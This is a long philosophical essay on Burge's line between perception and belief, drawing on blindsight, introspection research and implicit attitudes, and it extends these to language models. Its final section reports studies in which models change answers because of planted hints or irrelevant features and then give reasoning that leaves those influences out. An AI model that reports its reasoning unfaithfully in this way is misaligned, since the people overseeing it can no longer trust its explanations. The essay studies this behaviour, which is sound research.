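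Gross doubts that perception requires memory. Burge argues that an animal must be able to use what it perceives, and that it must retain the content because it cannot always use it while perceiving. But Burge also allows for a very simple animal that sees only lightness or colour and has no sense of space. If this animal closes its shell immediately in response to what it sees, it has used its perception without retaining anything. All real animals with perception may have this kind of memory, but an artificial system might not.

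Later, when you are in another room and can't see the mug, you could still find it in the dark because you have a mental map of the kitchen. The map draws on perception but isn't specific to sight or touch. Burge classes it as pre-conceptual cognition, along with certain representations of magnitudes, some products of long-term memory and some operations on visual working memory. These states count as cognition because they require processing beyond perception, and as pre-conceptual because they lack the structure of a proposition. Perception can therefore give rise to perceptual memory or pre-conceptual cognition without producing a belief.

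### The structural criterion

Burge thinks that the most fundamental divide among representations lies between pre-conceptual states and propositional ones. Pre-conceptual states have the form

that F

or "those Fs". Your perception of the mug has roughly the content *that white, cylindrical body*. The "that" picks out one particular thing, and *white* and *cylindrical*, which Burge calls attributives, characterise it and so help to pick it out. The result resembles a noun phrase. It can be inaccurate, since the mug may really be pale yellow, but it falls short of a complete statement. The mug's place on your mental map has the same form: *that body there*.

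In vision, many such elements occur together in an iconic array, which works more like a picture than a sentence. In *Review of Tyler Burge*, Schwarz asks whether someone looking at a cloudy sky has one "that" for the whole sky or one for each cloud. Burge's array can include both, since it contains attributions at many levels of detail, but he gives no rule for counting the "thats".

The thought *that mug is full* has a different structure. "That mug" already picks out the mug, so "is full" doesn't have to help identify it. By Burge's criterion, a state is propositional if it contains an element whose main function is not identification. The clearest cases are thoughts that identify nothing in particular. For example, someone can think that cats are mammals without having any individual cat in mind. Gross describes this as a kind of freedom from the here and now, which perception lacks.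 The most primitive propositional states are perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that the mug is white. These beliefs replace perception's attributives with conceptual counterparts.

Propositional structure marks an ability to make propositional inferences, such as concluding from "this mug is full" and "full mugs spill on the stairs" that this mug will spill on the stairs. Burge distinguishes these inferences from other transitions between states, including the steps inside the visual system, the step from seeing the mug to reaching for it, and even the step from seeing the mug to believing something about it. Harman, however, would count the visual system's steps as inferences from beliefs.

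You usually can't tell a state's level of representation from what it represents. You can see a mug's shape, remember it as part of a mental map and think about it, and all three states attribute the same property. Burge does make some exceptions. He holds that only concepts can represent economic recessions, and that the perceptual system proper does not represent teacups as teacups. But researchers who learn only that a state represents length can't tell which of the three levels it belongs to.

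### Why report is not the test

The structural criterion does not include consciousness or speech. Burge treats unconscious beliefs and intentions as basic to explaining what individuals do, and he rejects the claim that only conscious perception is genuine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* says he holds that many animals and human infants apparently have thoughts, and so have concepts, although they cannot reflect on them. Ordinary adults cannot reflect on much of their own cognition either.

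Burge calls introspection and other armchair methods "epistemically worthless" for finding the border between perception and cognition, because the processes involved are too fast, too complex and too far from consciousness. His later book *Perception* likewise bases the distinction on scientific research rather than on introspection or everyday talk about perception.

This conflicts with Stich's access test. Suppose a state has propositional structure and takes part in inferences, but by its nature can never reach awareness. Stich would be very reluctant to call it a belief, while Burge could accept it as one. The mug's distance is the opposite case. You can report it, but the visual state behind your report has only the form "that F". For Burge, then, whether you can report a state does not show whether it has propositional structure.

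Burge is closer to Stich on inferential integration, since both connect belief with inference. But Stich considers how widely a state combines with others in inference, while Burge's criterion sets no minimum for this. They would also describe the rules behind a skill differently. Stich supposes that a speaker's mind stores grammatical rules as information. Burge holds that the visual system operates according to principles without representing them, much as planets follow Kepler's laws. If grammar works the same way, the speaker stores no rule that could count as a belief.

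A state that meets the criterion of propositional structure may still not be a belief, because desires and suppositions meet it too. Only the state's role in thought and action can determine whether it is a belief.

### Does Burge ask too much of belief?

Schwarz praises Burge for freeing perception from intellectual demands, but criticizes him for keeping those demands for all other kinds of representation. Schwarz's example is a jumping spider, which scans its surroundings and takes a complicated route to its prey. The spider often loses sight of the prey on the way, but must still represent its location somehow. Schwarz thinks Burge has to call this representation perception, because Burge reserves belief for creatures with a general ability to reason logically and allows the spider no other kind of representation.

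On the levels Burge described in 2014, the spider's record of its prey could be perceptual memory, or an entry on a mental map with the form *that body, over there*, without being a belief. Schwarz would probably ask why it isn't a belief, since it stores information about the world and combines with hunger to produce sensible behaviour. Burge can answer that the spider may be able to use the location only to get there. Someone who defines belief by its role in guiding action will not find this a good reason to deny that the record is a belief, but it is a real limit on what the spider can do.

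Schwarz also objects that Burge requires constancies by stipulation. Burge concludes that smell and taste are largely non-perceptual, that bees do not rely on perception when they fly fast along a route, and that sensations of heat have no accuracy conditions. Yet a hand that has been in snow can seem to misrepresent the temperature of tap water. Schwarz adds that successful Bayesian models of perception, which treat it as a weighing of probabilities, use a notion of content that isn't tied to constancies.

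Some of these verdicts could change even if the criterion stays the same. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, notes that blindfolded people can track a scent across grass, do worse with one nostril blocked, and can tell where a smell comes from without moving. If smell can locate its sources despite changes in stimulation, it may have constancies after all. The Bayesian models are a harder problem for Burge. If they require states that can be accurate or inaccurate where there are no constancies, then by his own standard of explanation he should give up the conjecture that perception requires constancies.

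Elisabeth Camp's *Thinking with Maps* (2007), which Burge cites in support of his own account of maps, poses another challenge to his divide. Camp argues that thought need not take the form of sentences, because maps also have parts that recombine systematically. A map that shows the mug to the left of the sink, and the sink to the left of the stove, also shows the mug to the left of the stove. A creature could draw this conclusion from the map and act on it. If that is reasoning, some thought is sub-propositional, and Burge's most important distinction wrongly excludes it.

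Burge holds that every marker on such a map still serves to place and characterise some particular thing. An ordinary map has no simple way to show that the mug is either in the sink or on the table, or that it will spill if it is full. This seems to be a real difference in what a creature can think, but it doesn't undermine Camp's point that maps can support thinking. The example also shows how Burge's criterion differs from Evans's generality constraint. A map with movable markers satisfies the constraint within its small repertoire, as the car's dashboard did, but it fails Burge's criterion because every element still helps to identify something.

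Recent work on animals still requires language-like structure for belief but finds evidence of it in more species. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), an abstract for a conference in Utrecht, proposes that an animal with beliefs must meet two criteria: it must have some representations with a language-like structure, and it must form, store and update them in ways similar to humans. For the first, the abstract cites signs of logical inference in parrots, baboons and chimpanzees, and tentative signs of abstract representation in bees. For the second, it cites the finding that many species, like people, justify effort by placing more value on what they worked for.

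The abstract treats language-like structure as a cluster of features that can occur separately, so some species may have only some of them and the lower bound of belief is fuzzy. That would be a problem for Burge's single sharp divide. It need not contradict his view of bees, because the state that guides a bee's fast flight could lack content even if the bee's other states have it. The abstract acknowledges that its method uses the human mind as the standard for other minds and could miss beliefs that work differently. Its reasons for starting there are that belief is a natural kind and that people know the human case best.

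### Where perception ends

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, agrees with Burge that perception is iconic, non-conceptual and non-propositional by its nature. Thinking can be iconic too, as when someone pictures a route. Block and Burge disagree about how to tell whether perception itself has produced a given attributive. Long exposure to one facial expression changes how people see an ambiguous face afterwards. Block takes this effect, known as adaptation, as a sign that the visual system represents expressions.

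Burge thinks Block is probably right about faces but denies that adaptation shows it. People recognise expressions from shapes, so if adaptation changed only how they perceive the shapes, any later judgment based on those shapes would change too. The same would happen when an expert recognises a type of piano, although there is no evidence that the visual system represents pianos. Burge therefore wants to combine adaptation with other evidence that is also not decisive alone, such as whether the effect depends on where the image falls on the retina, which brain areas take part, how quickly the response comes and how the person acquired it.

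Block argues separately that perception lacks the structure of thought, because you can think that something is brown or green but cannot see it as brown-or-green. A review in *Mind*, *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block* (2024), replies that this is true of experience but may not be true of the processing behind it. People do not see probabilities either, yet vision uses them. The reviewer also argues that perception must produce some concepts. A snake detector is useful only if it represents snakes as snakes, because snake-shaped hoses are harmless. In one line of experiments, people recognised ordinary categories in pictures shown for 13 milliseconds.

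These findings could move some concepts to the perceptual side of Block's border without undermining Burge's structural distinction. A detector needs to represent only *that snake* to make an animal jump back, and *that snake* is a noun phrase. The reviewer takes recognizing scenes, such as a bear catching a fish, as evidence for propositional structure, but *that bear catching that fish* is a noun phrase too. Evidence that perception can negate something or represent alternatives would be stronger evidence against both philosophers' views. Block also admits he has struggled with core cognition, the basic capacities that may form a third category between perception and thought. At least some of them fit naturally into Burge's category of pre-conceptual cognition.

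### A test of simpler explanations

Burge places a state at a higher level only when a lower one cannot explain what the creature does. Psychologists call a similar rule Morgan's canon. Burge's 2018 paper, *Do infants and nonhuman animals attribute mental states?*, applies this rule to experiments on young children. The paper is about whether infants attribute beliefs to other people, not whether they have beliefs themselves. Carruthers (2020), in *Representing the Mind as Such in Infancy*, thinks there is little doubt that infants have beliefs.

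In a typical experiment, a person puts a ball in a box and leaves, and someone else moves the ball to a basket. Infants expect the person to look in the box on returning. Many psychologists conclude that the infants represent the person as having a false belief. Burge proposes a simpler explanation, which he illustrates with a slug that registers a lettuce leaf and moves towards it without perceiving or intending anything. Infants might treat the person in the same way, as something that has registered the ball in the box, retained that registration and moved towards its target. They would then be tracking internal states without treating those states as representations.

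Jacob (2020), in *What Do False-Belief Tests Show?*, objects that infants respond differently to an ignorant person and a person with a false belief, even though both may have had no chance to register where the ball is now. Burge could reply that only the mistaken person retains an outdated registration.

Carruthers describes a 2015 experiment that is harder to explain in this way. Eighteen-month-old infants learned that an object that looked like a book was really a box. An experimenter either watched the demonstration or was absent. Later the experimenter tried and failed to reach the object on a high shelf, and the infants could offer either a real book or a box that looked nothing like a book as a substitute. They tended to offer the book if the experimenter had been absent and the box if the experimenter had watched.

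Burge can explain why infants chose the book when the experimenter had been absent, because that experimenter had registered only something book-like. The experimenter who watched had registered a box-like nature earlier and a book-like appearance now. If infants distinguish how the object looks from what the experimenter takes it to be, it is easy to explain why they expect the earlier registration to override the current one. Without that distinction, Burge needs an extra rule.

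Carruthers also objects that Burge asks for the wrong concept. Burge limits representation to states whose accuracy helps explain something in a mature science, because otherwise one could explain a tree's growth by what it wants. Carruthers replies that developmental psychologists study how children acquire the ordinary adult concept of a mind, and ordinary adults know nothing about perceptual constancies. This is a good defense of developmental psychology, but it doesn't challenge Burge's account of which states really are representational.

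The exchange exposes a weakness in preferring the lower explanation. Burge's scheme includes stored states, anticipation and even mismatches between a state and the world, and Carruthers points out that it can have exactly the same structure as the mentalistic scheme. The lower explanation then differs only in not using the word "representation", and no further behavioural result could favour it. Anyone who describes a language model's state as mere registration faces the same problem, and should be able to name a result that would show the state to be more than that.

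### Registration and constancy in a system that reads tokens

For a language model that processes only text, the nearest equivalent to the light on the eye is the sequence of tokens. The model's early activations plausibly register the tokens, because they are caused by the tokens, correlate with them, and have arguably acquired the function of correlating with them through training.

Many philosophers would call some of the model's states representations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy several leading theories of representation, because their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) focuses on mirrored structure and concludes that text-only models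 may well represent the world. Burge would not consider information, causal influence and selection sufficient, since the slug's response to lettuce has all three.

To find something like a constancy, researchers would look for a state that stays the same while the tokens vary. One candidate is the character count used in line breaking, since very different lines can have the same count. Another is the internal record of the board in a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues found this record and showed that interfering with it affected the model's behaviour. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so this record could also stay constant while the input changes.

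The salmon example shows why this is not enough. The eye needs constancies because the light leaves the mug's size and colour undetermined. But the text of a line completely determines how many characters it contains, and a list of moves completely determines the position on the board. A model could keep its count by adding a fixed length for each token, and describing that addition might explain every line break, including the wrong ones, without mentioning accuracy. If so, Burge would have reason to classify the count as registration. If the explanation did have to mention accuracy, the count would look more like one of his pre-conceptual magnitudes.

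Text underdetermines the world it describes. In "She waited by the bank," the bank could be a riverbank or a building. If a model had a state that identified the riverbank from many different clues, and that led to predictable errors when the clues were misleading, that state would be solving a problem much more like the one the eye solves. Researchers would also have to show that the model used this state. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that a match between the state and something in the world is not enough either, because two models can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input.

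Burge's account of perception may be of limited help here. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, points out that it starts with sensory systems that already have the right causal connections to their surroundings, which a language model initially lacks. But Burge's best sign of representation is a stable science whose explanations refer systematically to accuracy, and the study of language models could become one. Yetman argues that memorisation and look-up cannot explain everything models do, and that some of it depends on the sort of representations biological cognition uses. If such explanations keep succeeding, Burge's own method would favour accepting the states as representational.

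The structural criterion is easier to apply to AI systems because it does not mention senses. A model could combine *line* and *42 characters* as *that 42-character line* or as *that line holds 42 characters*, and a probe might find both elements in either case. The difference should appear in whether the model can, for example, suppose that the line holds 42 characters, deny it, or reason about what would follow if it did.

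### Thought without senses

Many critics of language models think a system cannot have propositional states without perception, because words mean nothing to a system that has never sensed what they refer to. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reconstructs the argument from two premises, that language models cannot sense anything and that nothing can really think without the ability to sense. If both are true, language models do not really think.

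Chalmers mainly argues against the premise that thinking depends on sensing. His counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense or even imagine anything. It might judge that one plus one is two and then prove that there are infinitely many primes. Avicenna described a similar case in the eleventh century, a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, and still affirms that he exists. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has working senses that he cannot use.

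Chalmers argues that pure thinkers, which can think but not sense, seem conceivable, so they are possible unless something rules them out. He considers several potential obstacles, including the theory that sensory representations partly make up all concepts. The evidence supports this theory for concepts like *red* but not for abstract ones like *two*, and evidence about humans does little to rule out other kinds of thinker. An opponent can still say that thought has some undiscovered nature that requires sensing. Chalmers grants that the argument is not conclusive, and he does not claim that language models think.

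Chalmers compares a language model, which receives and produces text, to a pure thinker that can also talk. Such a being could come to think about Barack Obama by reading about him, as people do with many public figures, because the name connects its thoughts to him through other speakers. It could not fully grasp the concept *red* or think of a seen object as *that*. It could still refer to a sentence in its input as *that sentence*, or follow another speaker's reference when told "That person is hungry."

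These substitutes matter because Burge gives reasons to doubt that thought is possible without perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1977 that anyone with fully conceptual beliefs must also have some beliefs that depend on a demonstrative-like relation to their object, as in *that red sphere*. The entry also describes thoughts about water or sofas as parasitic on basic perceptual categories, in ways that no one fully understands. But Burge allows that a person can acquire the concept of water by communicating with others. A language model might meet his requirement without perception if a relation to a piece of text can replace a relation to a visible sphere, but not if only perception can supply that relation.

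Whether processing text is a kind of perception depends on what a sense is. Chalmers lists three elements: input from outside, sensory experience, and analog or iconic representation. A language model clearly has input, but it is unclear whether any model has experience, and tokens are digital. Processing images as well changes this less than one might expect, since image files are usually digital too. Burge would ask instead about constancies, which an image model could have if it represented the mug's colour correctly under different lighting or its size correctly from different distances.

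If Chalmers is right, a model's lack of perception would not show that it lacks propositional states. Perceptual and propositional representation could also combine in ways that no animal exhibits. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a language model trained on text about colours arranges them in nearly the same way as a model that also processes images. Such a model might correctly infer that orange lies between red and yellow, but its concept of red might be as incomplete as that of a person who has always lived in a black-and-white room.

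## Human cases of sensitivity without report

On Burge's scheme, a person can perceive something without forming a belief about it. Some patients with brain damage seem to do this, since they respond to things they deny seeing. Healthy people can also fail to recognise what influenced a choice, and their quick responses can show a bias that they reject when they speak.

### Blindsight

When the patient known as GY was eight, a traffic accident destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain. He says he lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When researchers flash a bright spot in most parts of the right half of his visual field and ask whether he saw it, he consistently says no.

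GY does much better when he has to choose between two answers. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, describes a 1997 experiment in which a black circle flashed three times during one of two 600-millisecond intervals. GY often chose the right interval while reporting no awareness of the circle. In some conditions he can judge the direction of a moving stimulus with almost perfect accuracy. An earlier patient, DB, could tell X's from O's in the half of his visual field where he reported seeing nothing.

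Most researchers conclude that these patients have vision without awareness. Phillips argues that they have conscious vision of a severely degraded and unusual kind, and are cautious about saying that they see. The argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say so. Suppose that each trial gives the viewer some amount of sensory evidence, which varies at random but is higher on average when a stimulus is present. The viewer's sensitivity is

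d′ = (μₛ − μₙ) / σ,

where μₛ is the average evidence with a stimulus, μₙ is the average without one, and σ is the standard deviation in both cases. To answer yes or no, the viewer also needs a criterion, the amount of evidence above which the answer is yes. Its position, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages, in units of σ.

A viewer with sensitivity d′ = 2 and criterion c = 2 would say yes on only about 16 percent of the trials with a stimulus. With the same sensitivity, the viewer could say which of two intervals contained the stimulus about 92 percent of the time by choosing the one with more evidence.

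Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's criterion was about 2 in yes-or-no tests and about 0 in forced choice. For moving stimuli, this difference seemed to explain the whole gap between his denials and his accuracy. For static stimuli, he was still more sensitive in forced choice, even after they corrected for the advantage of comparing two intervals. They later suggested that his criterion shifts from trial to trial, which would make his sensitivity in yes-or-no tests look lower than it is.

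Another experiment bears more directly on belief. Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped pattern in either the upper or the lower part of his visual field and asked him where it had *not* appeared. When high-contrast stripes appeared in his blind field, he wrongly chose their actual location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as when he was asked for that location (64 percent). Someone who believes that the stripes are in the upper part can easily work out that the answer is "lower". GY's visual state seemed to bias his answer towards the stripes' location without combining with the instruction, so the state appears to have lacked inferential integration.

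Phillips offers another explanation. GY may have switched to the opposite answer only when he thought he saw the stripes, and otherwise answered as usual. With such a high criterion for seeing, he would seldom switch. Phillips also finds it puzzling that unconscious information should be available for a slow, voluntary choice but not for flexible use.

Weiskrantz, who studied DB, pointed out that a patient can perform equally well in the blind and sighted fields but report awareness in only one. Phillips replies that equal performance need not involve the same kind of vision. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour.

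Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that caution explains some of the findings and that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they argue that in other cases awareness is clearly more impaired than sensitivity, and that a change in criterion can be partly perceptual. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) raised the same question about another patient, GR. The dispute over awareness is unresolved, but both sides agree that patients can choose correctly while declining to say that anything is there. Even if GY has a faint experience of the circle, he doesn't seem to judge that there was one.

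### Not knowing what influenced a choice

In blindsight, people deny seeing the stimulus. Nisbett and Wilson studied people who were aware of the stimulus but not of its effect on them. In one of their 1977 experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the intended answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

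When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. For each cue, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many it had influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244 percent, so for some cues many more students reported an influence than were probably influenced.

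In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

People also reported influences that had not occurred. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people consult a shared theory of what is likely to affect them.

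Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The word pairs may also have been only one of several causes, and a student who mentioned a mother's detergent could have been giving a more important one. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used unsuitable statistics in several studies. The critics reanalysed one related experiment and found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, which sceptics confuse with the causes of the decision.

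*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested more ordinary decisions. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. For the average participant, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, the correlation was 0.57. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

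People can observe their own choices, so accurate reports could still come from inference. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. For homes, the participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. This suggests that people have some private information about how they choose. But the attributes were clearly visible, and the experimenters had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. People may know how much size matters to them in a home without knowing that an item's position in a row also affects their choices.

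### What indirect tests measure

Implicit attitudes are likes, dislikes and stereotypes that appear in people's quick responses and may conflict with what they say. Psychologists often measure them with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In a typical version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and white faces share one with pleasant words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. If someone is faster with the first arrangement, psychologists score this as an implicit preference for white people.

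A single person's score on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) is weak evidence of a hidden belief. Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, cites studies that link higher bias scores to subtly hostile body language and to favouring some groups when assessing job applications. However, *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination* (2013) notes that few studies had tested such predictions outside the laboratory. The website Replication Index reports that much of the variation in IAT scores is measurement error, and that after correction, race IAT scores agree closely with self-reports. Self-reports also often predict behaviour better than the part of the score unique to the IAT. Gawronski (2019) accepts that the scores are not a pure measure of bias, but argues that this does not make implicit bias irrelevant to discrimination.

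People can also predict their own scores. In 2014, Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their scores for five pairs of social groups before taking the tests. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications and found an average correlation of 0.56 between each person's predictions and scores, after correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 online. *Awareness and Calibration* describes a similar result for attitudes to baked goods, with a median correlation of 0.59.

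A state can therefore be implicit and still reportable. Asking for a prediction can also change what people say later. Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases* reports six studies in which people became readier to acknowledge bias after predicting their responses. Some of them may not have considered the right question before then.

It is less clear whether such predictions come from introspection. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found that people predicted their own gender-stereotype scores better than randomly chosen others did, so shared knowledge of stereotypes cannot fully explain their accuracy. But people also know their own explicit attitudes and could base their predictions on those.

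In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) tested whether people predict their implicit attitudes by introspection or by inference from their explicit ones. They created new attitudes in 4,448 participants and pushed the implicit and explicit ones in opposite directions. Participants' predictions were then either unrelated to their implicit attitudes or accurate only for people whose two attitudes still agreed. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* extends this work to eight experiments with 6,794 participants. The standardised relationship between prediction and implicit attitude was 0.38 among people whose attitudes agreed and 0.11 among those whose attitudes conflicted. People can thus report a state fairly accurately by inferring it from something else. A defender of introspection could reply that people have less to notice in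 an attitude created minutes earlier than in one they have had for years.

### Alief, unconscious belief or patchy endorsement

Philosophers disagree about what kind of state an implicit attitude is. Tamar Gendler's best-known example is a visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon who sincerely says that the bridge is safe but trembles while crossing it. Gendler thinks that the visitor believes the bridge is safe and has a different state, an "alief", that produces the trembling. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, describes aliefs as nonconscious states that develop earlier than beliefs and combine with motivation to produce behaviour. Gendler separates alief from belief mainly because new evidence can change a belief immediately, while the trembling continues despite every assurance. Similarly, people who sincerely believe in racial equality may have racist aliefs.

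Eric Mandelbaum argues that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs. Many psychologists had treated them as associations, like the link that makes people recognise "butter" faster after reading "bread". On that theory, changing an implicit attitude takes repeated experience rather than a single statement. Stammers describes an experiment that Mandelbaum uses against the theory. Half the participants read one sentence saying which of two invented tribes was peaceful and which was savage. The others completed 240 trials that paired the tribes with those ideas. Both groups then showed equally strong implicit attitudes. The experimenters next reversed the descriptions. A new sentence partly changed the readers' attitudes, but extensive retraining had no effect on the other group.

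In another experiment, participants saw photographs of people paired with unpleasant things, and then learned which strangers those people disliked. The participants showed an implicit preference for these strangers, as though they had reasoned that their enemy's enemy was their friend. If implicit attitudes only added up associations, the strangers should have seemed doubly bad. This is good evidence that at least some implicit attitudes have propositional structure, although it doesn't show that they are beliefs.

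Neil Levy accepts much of this evidence but denies that implicit attitudes respond to reasons consistently enough to be beliefs. In one experiment he cites, people's implicit attitudes to fictional characters changed when they read new information about the characters, but did not change back when they learned that the information was false. A person can also have biased attitudes and egalitarian beliefs for years without either changing the other. Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" and treats them as a separate kind of mental state.

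Stammers objects that this requires every belief to be more responsive than every implicit attitude, with a clear gap between them. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could reason from any two of these beliefs without noticing that the three could not all be true. By contrast, people who saw "9 − 4 − 3" too briefly to be aware of it were faster to say "two". Stammers concludes that beliefs and implicit attitudes lie on a continuum and overlap in the middle. The subtraction example is less convincing than the Lewis example, because a momentary response to a sum has little in common with a lasting prejudice.

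Gendler and Levy both add a new class of informational state to the usual list, which already includes deliberate acceptance, beliefs that people can easily report, beliefs that they are less ready to report, and Stich's subdoxastic states. Thompson argues that the reasons for adding one class would justify adding many more. A new class isn't needed to explain someone who says one thing while holding a contrary belief that they are less ready to report. Others explain the conflict by saying that the person is irrational, or that the mind contains separate sets of beliefs. The evidence on implicit attitudes does not decide between these options, partly because Mandelbaum appeals mainly to structure, Levy to integration, and Gendler to the speed of revision.

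### Are avowals better candidates for belief?

Gendler and Levy accept that what people sincerely say expresses their beliefs, and question only whether the unspoken state is a belief. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that neither state has a better claim to be a belief. This argument opposes intellectualism, the view that only the states behind speech and conscious judgment are beliefs. Intellectualists say that only these states respond properly to evidence and combine properly in inference.

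Spoken states often respond badly to evidence. A baseball fielder who sees the ball leave the bat can run to where it will land but cannot say where that is, so what the fielder sees informs only the unspoken state. A meat-eater may dismiss every report of cruelty in the meat industry and change their mind only after visiting a slaughterhouse. In an experiment that Marley-Payne cites, basketball experts who had to give and analyse reasons before predicting a result were less accurate than experts who did not.

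What people can report is not always well integrated either. Many people can spell "deny" when asked but cannot think of a four-letter English word that ends in "eny". Unspoken states, by contrast, can be quite well integrated. In one of Marley-Payne's examples, Ben hears that a bridge is closed and tells people he will take another route, but then sets off towards the bridge out of habit. He takes his dry cleaning with him because the cleaner's is on the old route, so whatever state is guiding him combines with his other plans.

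Marley-Payne concludes that any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action in the right way counts as a belief, whether or not the person can express it. Marley-Payne still agrees with Stich that stored rules of grammar are not beliefs. Most of the examples are imaginary, and they show more clearly that expressible and inexpressible states both fall short of an ideal than that the two are equally sophisticated.

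Keith Frankish accepts that both can be beliefs but thinks they are different kinds of belief. Conscious, reflective beliefs usually respond to argument and change faster, so anyone trying to change a person's behaviour needs to know which kind is causing it. Marley-Payne prefers to say that people believe things relative to a task. On this view, when Ben talks about his journey he believes that the bridge is closed, and when he drives he believes that it is open.

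### Applying these cases when consciousness is unknown

Signal detection theory applies to any system that gives answers, whether or not it is conscious. If a language model denies that a line has more than 40 characters, it may have the information but a high threshold for saying yes. Researchers could test this by making it choose the longer of two lines. Choosing correctly more often than chance would show that the model is sensitive to length, but calling this "blindsight" would assume that the model had no experience of the lines. Researchers can at least compare GY's blind field with the half of his vision that he says is normal, but they have no such comparison for a language model.

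Researchers have also used Nisbett and Wilson's method on language models. They change a feature, check whether the model's choices change, and ask the model what influenced them. Comparing the model's answers with an observer's is useful too, but a model trained on human writing has learned many of the theories people use to explain choices, so its explanation could be right for the same reason an observer's guess is right. Kurdi and colleagues' approach would help because it tests cases where the state in question differs from what the most obvious evidence would suggest.

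People and models may fail to report an influence for different reasons. A shopper might deny out of embarrassment that an item's position affected their choice, whereas a model might deny an influence because training rewarded that kind of answer. Trembling on a glass bridge is evidence of fear partly because we know how frightened people's bodies react, and a language model has no body to react this way.

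Marley-Payne's argument carries over better to models, because sensitivity to evidence and inferential integration concern what a state does. If a model's statements conflict with its other behaviour, the statements do not automatically show what it believes. An intellectualist can still favour people's avowals because they usually express conscious judgments, but that reason applies to a model only if the model is conscious.

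## Behavioural experiments on language models

Researchers can give a language model two versions of an application that differ by one sentence and see whether its decision changes. Unlike a person, a model in a fresh conversation does not remember the first version, which makes it much easier to find out what influences it. Some philosophers think behaviour can also settle whether the model has beliefs.

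### Influences that models do not mention

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified the choice in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. When a hint changed their answer, these models usually did not mention it either.

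The experimenters had planted these clues. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on more ordinary decisions without choosing them in advance. For each task, a language model read 30 sample cases and suggested features that might matter, such as an applicant's religion or writing style. It then rewrote many cases in pairs, with one version emphasising a feature and the other playing it down or removing it. The model under test accepted or rejected each version and wrote out its reasons.

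Most pairs get the same decision twice. McNemar's test ignores these and uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. If the feature makes no difference, flips in each direction should be about equally common. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the usual statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose 100 decisions flip, 60 in one direction and 40 in the other. The statistic is 20² / 100 = 4, just above 3.84, which chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. Arcuschin and colleagues required stronger evidence because they were testing many features at once, so they divided the one-in-twenty level by the number of features.

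The researchers then used another language model to check whether the reasoning behind the flipped decisions cited the feature as a reason. Repeating a detail from the application did not count as citing it, but dismissing the detail as "not a factor" did. The researchers dropped any feature that was cited in more than 30 percent of the flipped cases. They call the remaining influences "unverbalized biases", using "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

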